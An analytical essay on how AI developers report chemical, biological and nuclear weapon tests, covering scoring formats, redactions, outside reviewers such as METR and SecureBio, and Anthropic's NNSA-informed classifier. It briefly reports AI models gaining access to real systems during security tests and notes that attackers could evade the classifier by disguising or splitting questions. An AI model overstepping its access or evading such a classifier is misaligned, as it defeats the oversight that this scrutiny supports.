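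The stricter format can separate models whose knowledge differs only slightly. If every question listed five statements and models judged each one independently, a model that judged 81% of the statements correctly would get all five right about 35% of the time. A model that judged 85% correctly would do so about 44% of the time. A four-point difference in knowledge would become a nine-point difference in scores. In the easier format, a model only has to pick the most likely answer, so it can do well with patchier knowledge. Reed and colleagues suspect that o1 and o3 had both reached that format's ceiling.

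The format also affects comparisons with people. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities under the stricter rule. Both models scored higher under the same rule, so the finding that they outperform experts holds. But comparing the experts' 22% with the models' 59%, which was scored under a different rule, would greatly exaggerate the gap.

OpenAI had not hidden anything here. Its report named the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. The early version of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. Readers had neither a warning that the format might matter nor a second set of scores to show that it did.

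Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives separate scores for two question formats. It compares Meta's programming model, CWM, with three other openly available models on a private test of biological know-how. On 200 questions with a single correct answer, CWM scored 69.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 71.8%. On 100 questions with several correct answers, CWM scored 28.7% and Llama scored 40.7%. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the wider gap on the second set may be partly chance, but a reader who saw only the first set of scores would not have suspected it.

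### Model reports in 2026

The 2025 comparison is now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was improving. The reports on CWM and Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that it has continued to improve, though unevenly. (Meta's report is dated May 2026 but cites web pages its staff consulted in September 2025, so some of the work is probably older than the date implies.)

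Meta published much more about elicitation than Reed and colleagues had found anywhere. It printed the six prompts it had tried on the biological tests and the score each produced. On the virology test the scores ranged from about 20% to 24%, so readers can see that the choice among those six prompts made little difference. Meta also disclosed how often each model refused to answer. It acknowledged that it had not tested what a malicious user could achieve by retraining the model, which is a serious limitation for a model that anyone can download and alter.

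Meta gave no sample question from its private tests, even though experts wrote the questions about stand-in organisms with less potential for harm. The laboratory methods may carry over to dangerous organisms, so hazard could still be a reason for caution, though a weaker one than for questions about the dangerous organisms themselves.

Anthropic published the scale experts used to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1, which runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights worthy of a world-leading specialist). It also disclosed that two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. An average would have hidden this disagreement, which outsiders would want to know about.

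When Anthropic changed the software that runs its virology test, it reported results from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher with the old software (0.59 to Claude Mythos 5's 0.56), but Mythos 5 scored higher with the new software (0.59 to 0.55). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Having both sets of scores lets readers see that the test doesn't reliably separate the two models. With only the new scores, they might have concluded that Mythos 5 knew more virology.

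Published details also give critics something definite to object to. Anthropic reported that in one design task the model could use a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and the human participants could spend up to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, priced the tokens at $50 and the participants' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and gave these figures as grounds for suspecting that Anthropic had given the model too little to work with. Anthropic could respond by rerunning the task with a larger budget. If it had published only the score, the reviewers could have said only that elicitation might have been poor, which is true of any test.

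A careful reader can find other problems in the same report. In its summary, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says several scores come from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. The second statement is probably accurate, since it is more specific and Anthropic repeats it elsewhere. The error may be trivial, but it concerns which model the company tested, and nobody outside the company would have noticed it in a shorter report.

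Anthropic still doesn't say clearly what would have changed its conclusion. Mythos 5.1 passed several of the company's benchmarks of "notable capability", including one in which it predicted the properties of modified viral shells. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, because it regards passing the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. It named four disqualifying weaknesses, including a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Naming them comes closer to specifying what would disprove the conclusion than anything Reed and colleagues found in 2025, but a critic can't tell how original the model's ideas would have to be to change Anthropic's mind.

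Outsiders also can't tell from the company's actions whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic extended some of its safeguards for Mythos 5.1 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 essay, proposes publishing a series of levels between the existing thresholds so that observers can follow decisions about models that fall between them.

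Outside testers have shown that fuller reporting is practical. SecureBio published a technical report with all its benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and a full description of its methods. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio disclosed that it had access to the model for only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. But developers and testers still don't report in the same way. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published by the security nonprofit NTI in August 2026, describes a new group that is working on common practices. The group wants reports to distinguish tests of a model from tests of its safeguards, of a complete system or of the people using it, because each kind supports different conclusions.

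### Evidence too dangerous to share

In 2023, people on an internet forum argued about how to treat evidence they could not see. Several papers had warned that openly released language models could help bioterrorists, and some had called for legal restrictions. Releasing a model openly means publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which lets anyone run it and remove its safeguards. A critic reviewed the papers and concluded that none demonstrated any added risk from the models of the time.

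A SecureBio employee agreed with that assessment and wanted one of the studies, by Gopal and colleagues, repeated with a control group that had no language model, to show how much the model had helped. But the employee thought the critic had overlooked information hazards, since the researchers had probably based their views partly on evidence they couldn't share, such as a realistic route to a pandemic virus. The employee conceded that someone who has misinterpreted a dangerous example is still wrong, however good their reasons for keeping it secret.

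The critic replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must meet an unusually high standard. The critic said it should explain as much of its reasoning as it can, say what evidence would count against its case, and pay well-informed opponents to work with it. The employee pointed out that democracies already make laws about spying and nuclear secrets based on intelligence that voters never see. Another participant answered that governments can produce secret evidence whenever they want, and cited the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

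Unseen evidence deserves less weight the more often the people who appeal to it would do so even if they were wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives serious help to bioterrorists. An organisation then announces that it has secret evidence of this, which it would do 90% of the time if the claim were true. If it would make the same announcement only 10% of the time when the claim was false, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 79%. If it would do so 60% of the time, because it misreads examples or benefits from the alarm, the estimate should rise only to about 39%.

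Outsiders can't check secret evidence, so they have to judge the organisation by what it has made public. They have reason to doubt its authors' judgment about the secret evidence if they published a paper without a control group, and reason to trust it if the organisation has a record of admitting that its tests were weak and saying what would show it was wrong. Agreement among several experts also counts for less if they all formed their views from the same hidden example, because they may all have misread it in the same way.

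Little of the argument over open models depended on secrets. The employee set it out in steps: models without safeguards would soon be able to give dangerous help; developers might manage to add effective safeguards; anyone with the weights could easily remove them; and the law should therefore make those who release weights liable for misuse. Only the first step relied on hazardous information, and the employee thought researchers could test even that reasonably safely. Trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues have since partly tested it, and both teams published their results without the dangerous details.

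### Redacted examples

The most direct objection to publishing example questions is that they may be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues answer it with an invented example that is mostly blacked out. The question asks for a laboratory protocol to alter a pathogen, but the pathogen's name and the trait to be altered are missing. The sample answer is a short outline with its key terms removed. A note gives the approximate length of each of the two longest deletions, such as 600 words for four steps of the protocol. The example's imaginary developer adds that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and has a level of technical detail typical of the test.

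A reader can learn from the redacted example that the test demands long, detailed procedures instead of isolated facts, that it assumes a well-equipped laboratory, and that the sample question is a middling one. Outsiders could not learn these things about Anthropic's private set of 33 weapons questions in 2025. Because the reader still can't check whether the sample answer is correct, a redacted example helps them judge what a test measures but not whether its answer key is right.

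Careless redaction could leave enough for a specialist to guess the missing words. Harmless pieces could also add up to a method. That risk is much smaller with one question than with a whole test, but it would grow if the developer published a new example with every model. Reusing the same example would avoid this and also show readers that the test had not changed.

A developer could also choose an example question that makes its test look harder or more relevant than it is. For full credit, STREAM requires the developer to state whether the example is representative, but outsiders could not check this. A better safeguard would be to let someone outside the company draw the question at random before anyone redacts it, which would reveal nothing more to an attacker.

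## The case for reviewers with confidential access

Letting an outsider draw the example question is a small version of a wider proposal, in which a developer would open its withheld test records to a trusted intermediary. This reviewer, from outside the company, would read the evidence and tell the public what it saw, what it concluded and what the developer removed. Only a handful of extra people would see the hazardous details, and everyone else would get an opinion from someone who doesn't work for the developer.

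*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone would not be enough, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. It points out that companies already show private records to financial auditors, who publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Anthropic makes a similar case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it gives outside evaluators access to safety information it can't publish, and that they then share evidence and conclusions. Neither source is disinterested. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, and a developer may prefer showing information to an evaluator it has chosen over publishing it.

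### The attestation rule

The STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a simple form of confidential review. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the model report. The independent party then publishes a statement about the withheld material, called an attestation, and the developer loses no points for the omission. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to involve a hazard, but developers may use the rule for any detail they reasonably believe should not be public.

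The rule doesn't specify how detailed the attestation must be. If a developer withholds 33 weapons questions and sends them to an institute with the answer key, the institute might write only that it has received the file. Or it might write that two of its biologists checked the key, found three wrong answers and thought the questions were easier than the developer had claimed. Both statements are relevant to the withheld material, and the general rule requires nothing more, but only the second would help a critic. A useful attestation would also include how long the reviewers had and whether they accept the developer's conclusion.

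### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to tell readers how thoroughly they checked their conclusions, and propose four AI Assurance Levels for doing so. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

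The difference matters for weapons tests because a first-level reviewer can say whether the transcripts it received support the developer's conclusion, but not whether the developer sent all of them. If the developer left out the run in which its model did best, the reviewer might never find out.

Even a sound audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should include the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. An attestation about one version of a model would therefore not cover a later version with different training.

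In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. She also doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that others can't inspect. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Tests of weapons-related capabilities have a somewhat firmer basis, since McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement about which levels of capability are worrying in chemistry and biology than in many other fields. Cotra's objection still applies to any developer that hasn't said what result would overturn its conclusion, because the auditor then has no fixed standard to check the result against.

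### Keeping the evidence secure

Every reviewer is another place from which hazardous material could leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out a way to manage this for the British defence think tank RUSI. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and engaged 39 experts. The framework has seven categories of security risk:

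- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix then rates how severe each risk is for six types of access, which range from asking a model questions to seeing its internal workings, its training data or the data used to test it. Hurel and colleagues match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles, drawn from ordinary security practice, are that each person should see only what they need, for a limited time, and that everyone should plan for an eventual break-in.

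Several of the seven categories concern the model itself, but someone auditing a weapons test may need only the questions, transcripts and marking. In that case, the main dangers are accidental exposure, stolen passwords and copies that nobody deletes. The developer could reduce all three by having the reviewer read the material on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which part of the audit team sees the most sensitive records on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

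Attackers have already targeted reviewers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

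### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published the rules it follows in its assessments. They expand on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. It asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, and says so publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement next to the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

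The rules on redaction treat commercial secrets and hazards differently. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio decides what is hazardous by checking the material against its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, or consulting people from universities, civil society and government. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

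This would answer much of the complaint that developers use the word "hazard" to cover several kinds of secret. Some cases would remain difficult. For instance, a model's high score on a weapons test might both embarrass the developer and reveal commercial secrets by exposing a new training method. The published rules do not specify who would decide such cases.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts no money, and it discloses which. It never makes funding depend on the results. It also discloses other conflicts of interest and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work.

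### How METR reviews a developer's report

METR has described its procedure in unusual detail. Its reviews of Anthropic cover dangers other than weapons, but someone reviewing a biological test could follow most of the same steps.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact and the text that would replace them. The team could discuss the documents with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel, but at first it couldn't share them with the rest of METR. Anthropic also supplied samples of test data and an unredacted draft of a review by one of its internal teams.

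METR then sent written questions, starting with a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. It asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, and why. One assumption was that Anthropic had told METR everything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, presumably so that someone might notice a false one.

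Follow-up questions can lead a company to correct an answer even when nobody suspects it of dishonesty. Anthropic first said that one pressure during the model's training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR then sought to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one interview is limited evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into its newer models.

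METR judged the redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small, clearly marked and justified. Only the redactions about those computing estimates and the differences between two models were material to its own assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and the final report described the kind of information METR had received. Readers could therefore tell which part of the argument rested on figures they couldn't see. METR also tried to mark which of its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

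Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, so METR's published review listed fewer issues than an earlier draft had, with 9 minor and 3 significant issues instead of 17 and 6. Without METR's footnote giving the earlier numbers, readers would have thought the original report sounder than it was. To avoid this problem with another Anthropic report, METR published two reviews in March 2026, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version, and recommended that people read the first. METR again applied the four redaction criteria and marked the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence (METR, 2026).

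METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on non-public material, including some from the March review. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign, since the model's release, that the model had the abilities in question. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

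A reviewer of a weapons test could make the same distinction by saying, "We think this model is below the threshold, but the published scores don't show it." Critics would then know that their complaint about the evidence was fair even if the developer's conclusion was right. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report, so readers had no outside opinion about those omissions.

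### Who has the last word on redactions

METR's independence from the companies has varied from one agreement to the next.

| Publication | What the companies could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 review | Anthropic could check the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| May 2026 report on four companies | Each company approved the use of its non-public information, but none could approve the report itself | METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant |
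| 20 October 2026 review | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions |
| 5 November 2026 assessment | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the facts it wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report. It showed the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask them to approve it.

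The agreement also let any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen the same list of four names. METR could prevent this next time by announcing the participants at the start.

METR disclosed other compromises. It needs good working relationships with the companies, which affected how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report more credible in one way, but they also show that readers can't treat METR's silence about a company as approval.

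The terms did not improve steadily. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their whole review. They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

The most thorough review also had the largest redactions. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in the resulting study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them to protect "confidential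 information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions concerned rival developers, not people trying to make weapons. So even if confidential access lets a reviewer examine hazardous evidence, commercial secrecy can still keep much of the reviewer's reasoning from the public. Access also didn't remove the need for judgement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

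Confidential access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that outsiders could not have found. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer sounded more confident in public than in private about a weapons test, a reviewer with both versions could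 catch that too.

METR has also investigated incidents. In August 2026 it published an unpaid six-day investigation at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to real systems during security tests, under an initial eight-week agreement that could be extended. METR would have wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it.

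METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. However, SecurityWeek reported that in August, before the investigation formally began, Anthropic was gathering material for METR when it found a batch of transcripts that its own search had missed. A scan of that batch revealed a fourth incident.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they review or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a fee from any one developer.

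An outside reviewer needs access, which a developer can refuse to renew. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

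METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the idea that it simply repeats what the company wants to hear. They can't show what it would have written if it had no relationship to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- auditors would have to disclose their financial ties
- standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient reviewer
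- people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new role
- an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation

Such a body might also assign reviewers to developers, so that companies would no longer choose their own. Government testers don't need a developer's money, but Hurel and colleagues note that the American testing centre also relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

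### Whether the reviewer knows weapons science

METR's October 2025 review expressly excluded help with biological weapons. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise in assessing advanced models and to know how tests of them can go wrong. Someone with those skills could judge whether the developer had brought out the model's full ability, but might not know whether a laboratory protocol in a transcript would work.

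SecureBio's scientists could judge the protocol, but the organisation is also a party to the dispute. It wrote the virology test that several developers use, and its staff have argued in print that practical skill is less of a barrier than many people believe. Without doubting SecureBio's honesty, a virologist who thinks amateurs could never assemble a virus might reasonably ask whether a different reviewer would have interpreted the transcripts the same way. Anyone who knows enough to mark the answers has probably formed a view about what they mean.

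Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could fill gaps in their knowledge by subcontracting or forming consortia. For example, METR could check the developer's records while SecureBio checked the biology. This would broaden the review's expertise but might not bring in differing opinions. The chemists Anthropic consulted about Claude Mythos 5.1 reached opposite verdicts. If Anthropic had consulted only one of them, the verdict the public received would have depended on which one it chose.

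### A panel with a sceptic on it

A small panel whose members have already disagreed in public would represent a divided field better than a single reviewer. The critics would choose at least one member. Another could be a scientist who finds the developer's conclusion plausible, and a third could be someone who has audited AI tests. Before anyone saw the evidence, the developer and its critics would agree on the claim in dispute and on what result would count against it.

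Each panel member would read the same records and answer the same written questions before the group discussed them, so that nobody just followed the most senior person. The panel would publish its votes and any signed dissents. A separate specialist would remove hazardous details, and the developer could request commercial redactions but could not block a dissent. The panel would name its members at the start, so that any resignation would be visible.

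A dissent could be informative without being dangerous. A toxicologist might write that she rejects the conclusion because the marking scheme gives credit to answers that would fail in a laboratory, and that the panel has withheld her examples. Outsiders couldn't check the examples, but they would know the dispute was about marking rather than the model's refusals or the computing budget.

An endorsement would also be stronger evidence if it came from a sceptic. Suppose outsiders think a developer's claim is as likely to be true as false. If a sympathetic reviewer would endorse the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, an endorsement should raise outsiders' confidence only to about 58%. If a sceptic would endorse it 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, her endorsement should raise their confidence to about 86%.

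No AI developer seems to have set up such a panel for a weapons test, though parts of the idea exist. Under STREAM, developers should report notable disagreements about their results. Brinsa attributes the main estimate in METR's November assessment to most of the METR staff who worked on it, which implies that some did not share that estimate.

A closer precedent comes from biology. In 2011 and 2012 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, examined two unpublished papers about bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. It first recommended withholding key details. After seeing revised versions in March 2012, it supported full publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. Because the vote was public, outsiders could see that a third of those voting still opposed publishing the second paper in full. One member,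 Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication, but the letter became public only through a leak. If a panel published its members' dissents, outsiders could learn of such objections without a leak.

Outside reviewers who lean the same way can misjudge the evidence even when they have full access to it. In 1976 the CIA let an outside group known as Team B read the classified evidence behind its estimates of Soviet military strength. Most of the group already distrusted Soviet intentions more than the agency did, and they concluded that the agency had understated the threat. Many of their claims later proved exaggerated. A panel on AI and weapons would therefore need both people who suspect developers of playing down the danger and people who think the danger is overstated.

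A panel would cost more than a single reviewer and would give more people access to the hazardous material. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak from a panel of five would be almost 5%. Having members read on site would lower that risk, as would showing each of them only the records relevant to the disputed claim. But a sceptic who has seen only a selection can fairly ask who chose the records, so the panel would need the power to request more.

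## What outsiders can check in the classified nuclear tests

A developer can let a review panel read the records of its biological tests because it holds them and controls access. But when the US government tests whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, the law may prevent even the developer from seeing the evidence.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is restricted without an official deciding to classify it.

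The rule can apply to people who have never seen a government document. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. It is even less clear how a court would treat a chatbot's output, but the Act's definition has no exception for information produced by machines.

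Suppose Claude answers a question about a weapon component with ten technical claims, of which nine are wrong and one is both correct and secret. A government specialist could record that Claude failed the test, but if she told Anthropic's staff which claim was the problem, she would confirm a secret to people without clearance. Without that detail, Anthropic would know that something in the answer was dangerous, but not what to remove from the training data or how to tell whether the next model was safer. A virologist who found a similar problem in a biology transcript could explain it to the company.

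A developer can avoid this difficulty by using only unclassified material, but then it can't test everything. OpenAI took that approach in its *o1 system card* (2024). It said that Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for two of its nuclear tests, and that o1 with its safeguards scored 70% on one set. OpenAI believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it acknowledged that it could not properly assess certain steps without classified information, and that a comprehensive test would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

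### Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA

Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Elsewhere the company gives April 2024, which may be when testing began. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced commercial model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

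After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic later told WIRED that the list was controlled but not classified. The company therefore received rules informed by the secret tests, but not the classified information behind those rules.

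Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. To test it, NNSA could not hand over classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from example prompts that NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. When it announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic.

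Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The partnership was still running in November 2025, but a political dispute then put it in doubt. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the military unrestricted use of Claude (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company's relations with the White House improved before another clash in June.

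Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without the government, but without NNSA it would struggle to update the list of indicators or to find out whether a newer model could give help that Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't. The agreements that the government's AI testing centre made with other developers in May 2026 also support classified testing. The wider federal testing framework was finalised in August 2026 but had not been published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) covered it.

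### What Anthropic has published

| Stage | Published | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing in a secure environment | Who did it, roughly when, and the first two models tested | The questions, Claude's answers, the marking and the verdict |
| Risk indicators | Their purpose, and the harmless subjects they should let through | The list |
| Test of the classifier | Rough number of prompts; detection rate, false alarms and overall accuracy | The prompts; how many were harmful; whether Anthropic kept any back while adjusting the classifier |
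| Use on real conversations | One kind of false alarm, and one case in which the classifier worked | How many conversations it flagged, and how many of those were harmful |

Anthropic can't see everything in the right-hand column either. It runs no nuclear tests of its own and says that NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance". This means that neither Anthropic nor a reviewer who works only from its files can audit the tests.

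There are obvious reasons to withhold the questions and answers from the secure tests. The same goes for the list of indicators, although it is unclassified, because someone who had it could learn which phrases to avoid. The case for withholding the verdict on whether Claude gave serious help is less clear. NNSA might be able to publish it without revealing anything about weapons, but attackers would learn from a "yes" that the model was worth asking.

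### What 96% accuracy means

The only result in Anthropic's short public announcement was that the classifier had distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. On 300 prompts, that is about 12 errors, but the figure doesn't show how many were missed harmful prompts and how many were false alarms. If half the prompts were harmful, the classifier might have missed 12 of the 150 harmful ones and raised no false alarms. With that 92% detection rate, it would let some would-be weapon makers through. Or it might have caught all 150 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 150 harmless ones. With that 8% false-alarm rate, it would flag about one in twelve of the students asking about reactors.

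According to Anthropic's longer technical post, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Even with these figures available, the two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it originally described the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations labelled harmful.

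An outsider can also work out from the three figures that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, not half. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that were missed must be the same prompts as the 3.8% of all prompts that were misclassified. For example, a set of 231 harmful and 85 harmless prompts, with 12 of the harmful ones missed, would give the published percentages. A program that flagged every prompt would have been right about 73% of the time on such a test.

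It would also mean that "zero false positives" is based on only about 85 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about one time in 20. The result is good evidence against a false-alarm rate of 8%, but not against one of 1% or 2%. Anthropic went too far in suggesting from this result that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

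The detection rate may be too high for a different reason. Anthropic adjusted the classifier after each round of checking, and its post doesn't say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts. If some prompts had already guided the adjustments, the classifier would tend to do better on them than on new ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that the artificial prompts were "clear examples" of harmful and harmless exchanges. A real attacker might disguise a question as coursework or spread it over several conversations.

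### False alarms when misuse is rare

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts in the test were harmful, but the proportion in real traffic must be tiny. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. This proportion, one in 10,000, is invented. The table assumes that the classifier catches 94.8% of the harmful conversations, except in the last row, where the hypothetical classifier catches all of them.

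| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | About half |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 3.5% | 95 | 35,000 | About 1 in 370 |
| 8% | 100 | 80,000 | About 1 in 800 |

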